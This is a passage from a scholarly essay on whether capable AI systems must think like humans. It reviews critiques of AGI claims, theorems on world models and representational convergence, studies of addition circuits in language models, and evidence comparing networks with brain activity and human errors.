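Other critics doubt that the models can do what Chen and colleagues say. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that developers train systems to do well on tests, and that performance can fall when conditions change slightly. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

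They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about current abilities, because it is a forecast and companies can be slow to use a capable system. The news experiment is more relevant. It shows that a difference in how an answer is reached has little effect in easy cases but a large one when the evidence is poor.

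Some of the dispute comes from the definition of AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. Daniel Story makes a related point at Daily Nous, that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body. Their example is an alien that communicates only by radio, which they say we would surely call intelligent. Story agrees that it might be intelligent, but says it couldn't do everything their definition seems to require.

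These objections have different consequences for transformative AI. Maudlin's table of answers would transform the world if anyone could build it, whether or not it counted as intelligent. Story's alien might do the same through its advice, but someone else would have to do physical work such as plumbing. Overconfidence when the evidence is poor is a more serious problem, because it could make a system unsafe to rely on in medicine or finance, where people most need good judgement.

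### The gaps that strange intelligence leaves

The dissimilarity view is well supported as a claim about what is possible. Machines already do some difficult things using methods humans don't use, and Griffiths gives a good reason to expect more of this. But the same arguments imply that AI will keep having unusual weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as their architectures differ. Anyone who thinks AI unlike human intelligence will transform the world therefore has to show that these weaknesses won't prevent it from doing so.

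In our multiplication example, program A made the same mistakes as people and assigned low confidence to those answers, while program B made ten mistakes on trivial problems and assigned complete confidence to them. An adult working with program B could reach a perfect score, because each would get right what the other got wrong. But the adult would have to redo all hundred problems, since nobody knows in advance which ten answers are wrong, so the program would save no work. Program A would save a lot of work, though some of its answers would stay wrong.

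If someone discovered that program B failed only on problems containing a zero, the adult could check just those, and the pair would be both accurate and fast. A defender of the dissimilarity view needs to show only that any gaps in AI's abilities fall outside the work that transformation requires, or that people and other machines can find and cover them easily enough. Finding the gaps is harder with a strange intelligence, because our experience of where people go wrong is a poor guide to where it will.

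## How far a hard task fixes the way it is solved

A machine can have strange gaps in its abilities only if it can do hard work in a strange way. If a hard task had just one good solution, any machine that did it well would have to do it the way people do. Defenders of the task claim need something like this to be true of human work, because it would justify the word "only". Defenders of universal features need it to be true more broadly, so that only a few kinds of mind could act well in the world.

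This is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have recently proved several theorems that bear on it. We think these theorems support the idea that capable agents must share some knowledge of the world they act in, but give much less support to the idea that humans and AI must hold or use that knowledge in the same way.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more those solutions resemble one another. They called this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions falls as the task gets harder. The principle was meant to explain why artificial neural networks trained on difficult tasks, such as recognising objects, often come to resemble parts of the brain. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the original statement as informal and gives a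 mathematical version.

The claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions is nearly trivial if "harder" means "with more requirements", because adding a requirement can only remove candidates. For example, 149 of the positive whole numbers below 300 are divisible by 2. Nine of those are also divisible by 3 and 5, and only one, 210, is divisible by 7 as well.

Even if a harder task has fewer solutions, those solutions need not be alike. The whole numbers whose square is at most 9 run from −3 to 3. Only −3 and 3 have a square of exactly 9, and they are as far apart as any two numbers in that range. A demanding task might similarly leave two good solutions that have little in common. The principle matters for human-like AI only if the remaining solutions are alike, and that claim needs proof or evidence.

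Whether networks converge on the same solution to a hard task can depend on what we compare. Yamins and Nayebi mention a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on tasks of varying difficulty. On harder tasks, the activity of networks from separate training runs unfolded more similarly, but their connection weights differed more.

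Cao and Yamins also assumed networks of a fixed size. A larger network can do everything a smaller one can, and often in more ways, so a task that small networks can solve in almost only one way may have many solutions in large ones. A task is hard in their sense if it rules out most of the candidate networks, even if people find it easy. Clearing a table may rule out more networks than long multiplication does.

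### Several ways to add

Addition shows how different two correct methods can be. To add 47 and 38 on paper, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85.

Small neural networks can learn to add without using digits or carrying. Neel Nanda and colleagues described the method in 2023, in networks that had learned addition on a clock face, where the numbers start again after a full turn. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To find the time eight hours after 7 o'clock, the network would add 210 degrees for the 7 and 240 degrees for the 8. The total, 450 degrees, is one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

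In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that other networks learned the same task with a different method. They named this method the Pizza and the rotation method the Clock. The Pizza uses the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 7 and 8, this point lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line.

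The two methods have different weaknesses. The numbers 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network that used only the midpoint could not work out 3 plus 9, but one that used rotation could. A test that left out pairs of opposite numbers could not distinguish the two networks.

Language models seem to use a more elaborate version of the Clock. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represented a number as a position on a kind of spiral, combining a straight line with four circles. The line tracks the number's size. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, so the one with 2 shows whether the number is even, and the one with 10 shows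 its last digit.

On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 38 is at 136.8 degrees. These add up to 306 degrees, the position of 85. On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 47 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. The circle of 100 gives the whole answer but puts neighbouring numbers close together, while the circle of 10 gives only the last digit but spaces the possible digits widely. A person gets the tens digit by carrying, but this method doesn't need a separate step for that.

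Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the spiral. They gave GPT-J a sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for a different number, and measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose. Inserting the real state raised the score by at most 8.34. Inserting a reconstruction from the spiral alone, which takes nine numbers to describe, raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. Removing the spiral from the model's state damaged the model's addition roughly as much as removing the whole state.

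This is good evidence that the spiral matters for addition, but it may not be the whole explanation. For multiplying by 1.5, the spiral worked less well than a general statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably store other information about numbers too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also report a competing account from Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than with a single algorithm. On either account, the models don't carry digits the way children learn to.

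All three models use much the same method, though two came from EleutherAI and the third from Meta. This supports the idea that language models, which have similar designs and learn from similar text, converge on similar methods. But schools don't teach this method, so growing similarity among AI systems doesn't necessarily make them more like humans.

A defender of the task claim can reply that addition is too easy to be a fair test. The contravariance principle predicts variety on easy tasks, and people add in several ways, such as on an abacus, on their fingers or from memory. We accept this reply. Addition shows only that getting the right answers doesn't by itself fix the method. Anyone who thinks that drug discovery or management fixes the method has to show that these jobs are hard in the sense of ruling out nearly all other methods.

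### What a good regulator has to model

One way to narrow down how a task can be solved is to prove that every successful agent needs a certain kind of knowledge. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to do this for regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter who adjusts to a pheasant's flight to hit the bird. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes harder to predict.

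Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators chooses one action for each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring one action, so it isn't the best possible. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler. Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state, a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to be successful and efficient.

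Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is too broad. Suppose a gardener keeps her greenhouse roof closed in all weather so that her seedlings stay dry. The outcome never varies, and her rule assigns the same action to rain and sunshine. By their definition the rule is a model of the weather, but she could follow it without knowing anything about the weather.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" its author has seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the 1970 paper defines "model" so loosely that its theorem has no bearing on whether agents need internal models. On Thobani's view, a model has to make predictions about what it represents, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions. Conant and Ashby also admitted that a more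 complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model, even by their own definition.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general replacement for the original theorem. An observer can always interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But these beliefs may be trivial, as the gardener's would be, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system. The replacement tells us even less than the original theorem about what is inside an agent.

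### World models from harder demands

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved more informative results by requiring more of the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that can adapt to changes in how their environment works.

Suppose an agent can see a barometer and decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It does well by taking the umbrella whenever the needle is low. If the agent learns that someone has jammed the needle and stops relying on the barometer, it is acting as if the weather moves the needle rather than the reverse. By seeing how an agent responds to many such changes, we can work out which causes it takes into account.

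Richens and Everitt proved that we can recover the true causal model from the choices of an agent that responds optimally to a large enough set of changes. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, but that kind includes only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. It therefore doesn't cover most work, which is meant to change the environment.

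Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed that restriction. Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, can see everything, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It pursues goals made up of several steps. If it is good enough at such goals, its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains an estimate of how the world responds to those actions. The error of that estimate is limited:

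|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

- P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.
- n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and must be more than 1.
- δ is the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

Even a rather unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can pursue long goals. If an action works half the time, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals must estimate that chance to within 0.1. For 201-step goals, the estimate must be within 0.05. An agent that handles 51-step goals with only half the best possible chance of success must still estimate the action's chance of working to within about 0.14.

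The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a robot must predict whether a sticky door will open more than 30 times in 100 pushes, and then make the pushes. It succeeds only if its prediction comes true. An examiner repeats the exercise with other thresholds. If the robot answers yes for thresholds up to about 60 and no above that, it is acting as if the door opens on about 60% of pushes. A robot that is good at these tasks must switch from yes to no near the door's true rate.

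Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure on an agent in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model of that world as long as the agent did well on average. They also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its action doesn't need such a model.

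These results bear on two disputes from earlier sections. LeCun thinks that a system can't plan without a world model. Richens and colleagues partly support him, because they show that no agent can be good at long goals without the information a world model contains. Sutton says language models have no model of the world. If a language model can reliably achieve long goals in some environment, it has the relevant information about that environment, whatever its designers intended. Testing is needed to establish whether it is that reliable. Richens and colleagues treat their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, since a model can't be avoided and an explicit one is easier to inspect. But the theorem also shows how a system could acquire a model that nobody designed.

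### How little a world model has to contain

In the theorem, saying that an agent contains a world model means only that an outsider can calculate a set of probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that any policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

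Maudlin's enormous table of stored answers illustrates the gap. If it listed the right action for every history and every goal, it would meet the conditions of the theorem, and the examiner could extract from it the probability of the door opening. Yet nothing in the table would picture a door or imagine pushing it. The theorem depends only on which action the agent chooses, so it applies equally to the table and to a person who runs through the possibilities in her head.

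The required knowledge is also more limited than ours in one respect. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even a perfect model of what each action would bring about doesn't generally settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. If a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients, they might cure exactly the same people, or each might cure the people the other would have failed. A doctor who knows only the two cure rates can't say whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived on the placebo. People ask such questions constantly, and Lake and colleagues' case for human-like learning relied on causal models richer than the theorem guarantees.

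Still, it guarantees more than most of the universal features we considered earlier. An agent that pursues long-term goals must have information about what its actions do, which a spam filter or a reflex doesn't need. Predictive knowledge of the world is therefore a good candidate for F, the features that every capable being shares, as long as F doesn't specify the form that knowledge takes.

### When two memories must match

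Most agents can't see everything, so they have to remember. Nayebi extends the world-model results to such agents, as does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). He measures an agent by its regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance:

regret = 1 − (agent's chance of success / best possible chance of success)

Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, so the best strategy is to always bet on rain. An agent that bets on rain three-quarters of the time and on dry weather otherwise will win 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). Its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best strategy, is 1 − 0.65/0.8, or about 19%. An agent with very low average regret can't often bet on the less likely outcome when the odds are clear.

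This limits what an agent can forget and still perform well. Suppose two patients look identical today, but one had a severe reaction to penicillin last year. A system whose memory doesn't distinguish them will make the same prediction about giving them penicillin, and must be wrong about at least one of them. Low regret on such questions therefore requires a memory that tells the patients apart. Nayebi similarly shows that an agent must keep track of changing conditions when they reverse which bet is best. For example, it may need to remember that there is an epidemic to judge a cough correctly. He compares such persistent variables to simple functional aspects of emotion, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything.

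Nayebi then compares two agents that take the same tests. Suppose that the regret of both agents approaches zero, and that both are minimal, meaning that their memories make only the distinctions the tests require. The two memories must then sort histories into the same groups, so each memory can be translated into the other without loss (an invertible mapping).

An invertible mapping can connect very different representations. One system might record the allergy as the word "allergic", another as the digit 1, and a third as an encrypted message. Anyone with the right key can translate among them, so all three match under the theorem. The theorem fixes what the systems store but not how they represent it, and it applies only to information the tests cover. If no test depends on the patient's name, one system may store it and another may not, though a system that stored it wouldn't be minimal.

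### A theorem about form

Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under stricter conditions, two networks must also represent information in a similar form. Their networks consist of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and applies a simple function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Two layers from different networks have *weak alignment* if a linear mapping, which only adds, subtracts and rescales, turns the activity of one into that of the other. A unit in one network may then correspond to a combination of many units in the other. *Strong alignment* requires each unit to correspond to one particular unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale.

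Their measure of difficulty is the number of units a task forces a layer to use:

m(ε) = the smallest k such that some network of the given design solves the task with error at most ε while using at most k units in that layer

A unit counts as used only if its bend, the point where its output switches between zero and a positive number, affects the next layer. Roughly, a layer is minimal if its units do recognisably different things, so none is redundant.

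The first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. It then follows that, in the earlier of the two layers:

share of units that are strongly aligned ≥ m(ε) / number of units in the layer

If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60 of them, at least 60 must correspond one to one, and all 100 must if the task requires them all.

An example with temperature as the input shows why. Suppose one network has a unit whose output is zero up to 20 degrees and then rises, and the other has a unit whose output starts rising at 25 degrees instead. Before the units apply ReLU, their signals are the temperature minus 20 and the temperature minus 25. Subtracting 5 turns the first into the second, so they are weakly aligned. After ReLU, one graph bends at 20 and the other at 25. Stretching a graph vertically or shifting it up or down can't move its bend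 sideways, so no linear mapping turns one into the other. The next layers can be weakly aligned only if the bends are in the same places, which means the units must match.

This still assumes weak alignment at both layers. A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes it only at the final layer, and the proof works backwards from there. If the final layers match, each network computes the same result from its own units in the previous layer. In a minimal network there is almost always only one way to do this, so those units must match too, and the argument repeats for the layer before that.

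The exceptions involve blocks of units that do something and then undo it, which would let two networks differ inside and still end up the same. Yamins and Nayebi prove that minimality rules out most such cases and that a random choice of parameters would almost never produce the rest. But training doesn't choose parameters at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it might favour the exceptions.

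Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. For a layer with d units:

share of units that align to accuracy θ ≥ 1 − (e² × L²) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, which has to be small, and L is the largest factor by which the mismatch can grow on the way back to the layer in question. Suppose e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, and the layer is five steps back and has 1,000 units. If the mismatch grows by at most half at each step, L is about 7.6, and at least 94% of the units must align. If it can double at each step, L is 32, and the formula doesn't guarantee that any units align. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the growth factors for real networks, so we don't know which case is more typical.

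### Whether the theorems reach humans and AI

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They present this as conditional on assumptions about brains and learning that nobody has confirmed. For a human worker and the AI that might replace her, we think meeting one of these conditions makes another harder to meet.

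The two conditions are that both systems do the same task and that both are minimal. Suppose the task is bookkeeping. A person and a language model could both do it, but neither would be minimal, because each can do things that bookkeeping doesn't require. The person can also swim, for example, and the model can write sonnets. To make them minimal, we would have to count everything each of them does as part of its task. But then the tasks would differ, because people have to keep a body alive and bring up children, while developers train a language model mostly to predict text and follow instructions.

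Even without minimality, the theorems imply that any two systems that do a task well must share the information it requires. Two good bookkeepers, for example, must both distinguish paid invoices from outstanding ones, whatever else they know. But their other knowledge can affect how they store and use that shared information, so Nayebi's exact match between memories no longer follows.

We also don't know how close either system comes to minimality in general. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because they save energy. They suspect that language models use a fairly large share of their units, since making the models larger keeps improving their predictions. Both are reasonable suggestions, but neither is a measurement. A brain might keep spare capacity to survive injury, which would make it less minimal.

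Two systems can give the same final answers without meeting the zippering theorem's assumption about the final layer, because they may still differ in the numbers from which they choose those answers, including how strongly they favour one answer over another. In our earlier example, programs A and B both got ninety long multiplication problems right but made different mistakes with different levels of confidence, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. It would be more relevant to an AI that closely matched a person's errors and confidence as well as their successes, but the behaviour of such an AI would already be human-like.

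A weaker kind of convergence doesn't require the same task. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different tasks, such as predicting text and recognising images, come to represent the world similarly because both kinds of data reflect the same reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is closer to the situation of humans and AI, who live in one world but learn from it differently. Yamins and Nayebi note that the hypothesis predicts much less alignment than contravariance does, and that the support for it is mostly experimental. In the next section, we therefore measure how closely AI and human representations align.

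A network's representations can map perfectly onto a human's even if the network solves the problem differently. Each number on a clock corresponds to exactly one angle, with 7 at 210 degrees. A small network's representations could therefore map invertibly onto a schoolchild's, even if the child adds by carrying digits and the network adds by rotating angles. The zippering theorem rules out some such differences by comparing networks layer by layer, but it requires the steps to correspond. Column addition takes another step for each extra digit, whereas the language models used the same fixed series of layers for one-digit and two-digit numbers.

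Defenders of the task claim can still use these results to argue that any system that successfully pursues long-term goals in the physical or social world must know much of what people know about how that world responds. This limited version of the claim rules out machines that succeed through shallow tricks, and it may be most of what some defenders wanted. To show that such work can be done "only by human-like routes", they would also have to show that it fixes how a system stores that knowledge and in what order it uses it. Nobody has yet shown this for any human job.

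## Whether AI systems become more human-like as they improve

If AI systems can do human-level work only by human-like means, they should become more human-like as they improve. The universal-features claim implies only that capable systems will come to share the universal features, F. On the dissimilarity view, we have no reason to expect similarity to keep rising, and it might fall once machines pass human performance.

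Researchers have compared neural networks with humans by how they represent things, how well those representations predict brain activity, and what mistakes they make. A network that becomes more human-like on one of these measures doesn't always become more human-like on the others. Some of the similarity also comes from training on text and photographs made by people, so it provides little evidence about what intelligence requires.

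### Agreement between networks

The best-known claim that likeness increases with ability is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, introduced in the last section. Huh and colleagues expect networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text to grow more alike as they become more capable. The hypothesis is named after Plato, who thought that the things we see are shadows of a more perfect reality.

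In one test, Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision networks more closely in which items they represented as similar. To see how the test works, suppose researchers show a vision network 1,001 photographs and give a language model the captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly. They do the same for each caption and count how many items the two lists share. If the lists share four items, the score is 40%. Two unrelated networks would average 1%, because ten items are 1% of the other thousand. The highest average Huh and colleagues found was only about 16%, and they didn't know whether the remainder was noise or real differences between the networks.

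*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. One reason is width, the number of values in a representation. Some similarity measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once, and they give two unrelated networks a score roughly proportional to the networks' width divided by the number of items tested. The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best chance match will usually be higher for the deeper networks.

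To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that an image of a harbour might be paired with a caption about a wedding. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They set a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores, counted anything below it as zero, and rescaled the rest. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. When a study reported the best match among many layers, they also took the best match from each shuffle.

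After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. For example, two networks might both place wolves next to dogs and foxes, but differ in how close together these animals are and in how animals as a group relate to vehicles. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

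Researchers still disagree about how much the correction shows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply based on dozens of existing models and thousands of training runs, argues that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend. If so, we don't know whether networks converge on the whole arrangement of items or only on which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour measures record which items are close, while many global measures depend on actual distances, so the contrast may not be between local and global similarity.

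*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that the measured agreement may partly reflect accidental correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. We think this objection is weaker against the neighbour results, because chance agreement on that measure depends mainly on how many neighbours and items the researchers choose, and the agreement held up in the shuffling test. But two networks could group the same photographs together for different reasons, so we agree with the paper that researchers should test how networks use their representations. One such test is model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test, and asks whether learning to predict the consequences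 of actions also makes networks converge.

These comparisons are all between machines, so they would support a claim about human-like AI only if machines were converging on something that humans share. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that if size, training and competence move models towards a true picture of the world, and brains have such a picture too, then the same factors should make models better at predicting brain activity.

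### Predicting brain activity

Researchers compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures or sentences. They fit an equation that predicts the recorded response of a neuron or a small brain region from the network's activity, then test the equation on new material. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also gave better predictions of responses in the inferotemporal cortex, which monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

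Schrimpf and colleagues reported something similar for language in 2021. Among the 43 language models they compared, those that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain responses better. Excluding measurement noise, the best models accounted for nearly all the variation in people's brain responses to sentences.

The trend in vision then reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) reported three experiments in which networks that scored higher on ImageNet, a standard test of identifying objects in photographs, were worse at predicting neural activity in inferotemporal cortex. The more accurate networks relied more on visual features that the cortex didn't encode. In a 2025 follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and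 Serre found that likeness to primate vision had levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as networks approached or passed human accuracy.

Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people find informative. These networks combined high accuracy with better predictions of brain activity, so high accuracy doesn't require a network to depart from the human solution. But the researchers had to supply human data to get this result, which we wouldn't expect if only the human solution worked.

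Other recent results are more favourable to convergence. Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv3 vision networks without labels and found that network size, the amount of training and the kind of images all affected how closely the networks resembled the human brain. The largest networks trained on the most human-centred images came closest. Gokce and Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models and found that larger ones behaved more like people and monkeys, but that their ability to predict brain activity levelled off. The disagreement with Linsley and colleagues may come partly from differences in training and brain recordings. On either account, accuracy doesn't determine how brain-like a network is, because networks trained differently can be similarly accurate but resemble the brain to different degrees.

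Brain-prediction scores can also mislead, for reasons similar to those that affect comparisons between networks. An equation with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit many different patterns, and Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that such fits can exaggerate likeness and that the choice of measure can change which model seems most brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues identified another problem in 2024. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later. When researchers split neighbouring moments between the data used to fit the equation and the data used to test it, a crude predictor based on closeness in time did better than language models. Some of the early language results may therefore have reflected how researchers divided their data.

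*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) tracked language models of eight sizes through training. The models became more similar to the brain's language network mainly as they learned the rules of language, and less as they gained knowledge and reasoning ability. Once they were better than people at predicting words, further improvement no longer reliably coincided with greater similarity. This is a problem for the task claim because knowledge and reasoning, which develop later, matter most for transforming an economy.

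### Human-like mistakes

A network's behaviour might become more human-like even if its internal activity doesn't. For example, if a picture shows the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, people nearly always call it a cat. Networks trained on ImageNet used to call it an elephant, because they relied on texture. In 2023, Google researchers reported that people choose by shape about 96% of the time and that most earlier networks did so only 20% to 30% of the time. Their very large network, ViT-22B, did so 87% of the time, and its errors were much more like people's than those of smaller networks.

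Reading shows a different pattern. People spend longer on words they don't expect, and a language model gives a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is in its context. A word with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of one in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If a language model's predictions resemble people's, its surprisal should predict how long they take to read each word. Oh and Schuler (2023) tested five models in the GPT-Neo family and eight in the OPT family on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. The larger models underestimated reading times for names in particular, because they were trained on far more text than a person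 reads and so assign higher probabilities to obscure names than a human reader would.

Kuribayashi and colleagues challenged this in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). Oh and Schuler had used each model's final predictions, but researchers can also extract rough predictions from earlier layers. For some of these layers, larger models' predictions matched people's reading times and brain responses at least as well as smaller models' did. This suggests that a large model's intermediate predictions may be more human-like than its final ones. But large models have more layers, so some of the improvement could come from picking the best layer out of a larger set, the same effect that Gröger and colleagues corrected for.

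Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether AI behaviour is becoming more human-like, because they reward agreement with an official answer. Ying and colleagues asked people to rate how supportive a remark from one benchmark was, on a scale up to 100. The remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The average rating was 69.4, and answers varied widely, but the benchmark labels the remark "unsupportive". A model that learned to give the official answer would score a point higher and become less like most people. To measure human-likeness, researchers need to record how people's answers vary and how confident people are in them, and few benchmarks include this information.

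### Inherited likeness

Even where AI systems become more human-like as they improve, the reason may be that more capable systems reproduce patterns in their human training data more accurately. As we noted when discussing Minsky, language models pick up our ideas from human writing whether or not those ideas are universal. Vision networks raise the same problem, because they learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take, often with labels that people wrote.

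In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) describes related work in which he asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions that the website Metaculus had already resolved. The three models made similar mistakes, with a correlation of 0.77. They also tended to guess too high or too low on the same topics as humans did before ChatGPT was available. Spiro's explanation is that the models inherited these mistakes from human text, which seems much more likely than that any forecaster would tend to make them.

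Inheritance can also explain why AI systems sometimes become more human-like and then less so. As a weak language model improves, its predictions come closer to what people expect. But when a model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, its predictions begin to differ from people's. If systems were instead converging on a single good solution, we would more naturally expect their likeness to humans to keep rising or level off.

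Systems that learn without human examples are therefore a better test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games or advice. McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked in its network for concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material, threats and the safety of the king. They recorded the network's activity on many positions and fitted a simple equation to predict from it, for example, how safe the king was. If the equation also works on new positions, the network must contain that information. For many human concepts, these predictions became more accurate as the network trained.

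This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because AlphaZero could not have learned these concepts from chess books. But a probe finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Some of the concepts also follow closely from the rules. Any player who wants to avoid checkmate has reason to notice an exposed king, much as Minsky expected any mind to discover counting.

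Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that don't appear in human games. They turned some of these into puzzles and showed them to four grandmasters, who became better at solving similar positions. So AlphaZero had found ideas that people had missed but could learn. This modestly supports Deutsch's view that we can in principle understand whatever another thinker discovers. But the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so we can't tell from this result how many others are beyond our reach.

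AlphaZero also shows that a system can share concepts with humans but use a different method. It examines tens of thousands of positions a second when choosing a move, while a grandmaster examines a tiny fraction of that number.

Spiro counted 14 design features of AI systems that research groups had invented independently, each between three and five times. They include attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and gating, which controls what information passes through. He thinks this resembles the repeated evolution of eyes, and that it shows common problems have few good solutions.

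The inventors were less independent than that comparison suggests. Spiro also made a stricter count, in which inventions had to come from different fields and have no authors in common, and attention still had four origins. But separate teams can read the same papers, attend the same conferences and hear about ideas from colleagues. Spiro calculates that, for each independent line of development, convergence in AI is about 50,000 times as intense as in biology. He attributes this to directed search, but borrowing ideas would also raise the figure.

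The count also doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. Spiro likens attention to the camera eye and gating to ion channels in cell membranes, but these analogies are loose. Even if the inventions were all fully independent, people made them using similar computers and training methods. We think AlphaZero is much stronger evidence of convergence than a count of engineers' ideas, because at least the network had no access to human ideas.

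### A workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a human-like feature of language models that no engineer had designed. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on a theory of how the brain makes information available for deliberate thought.

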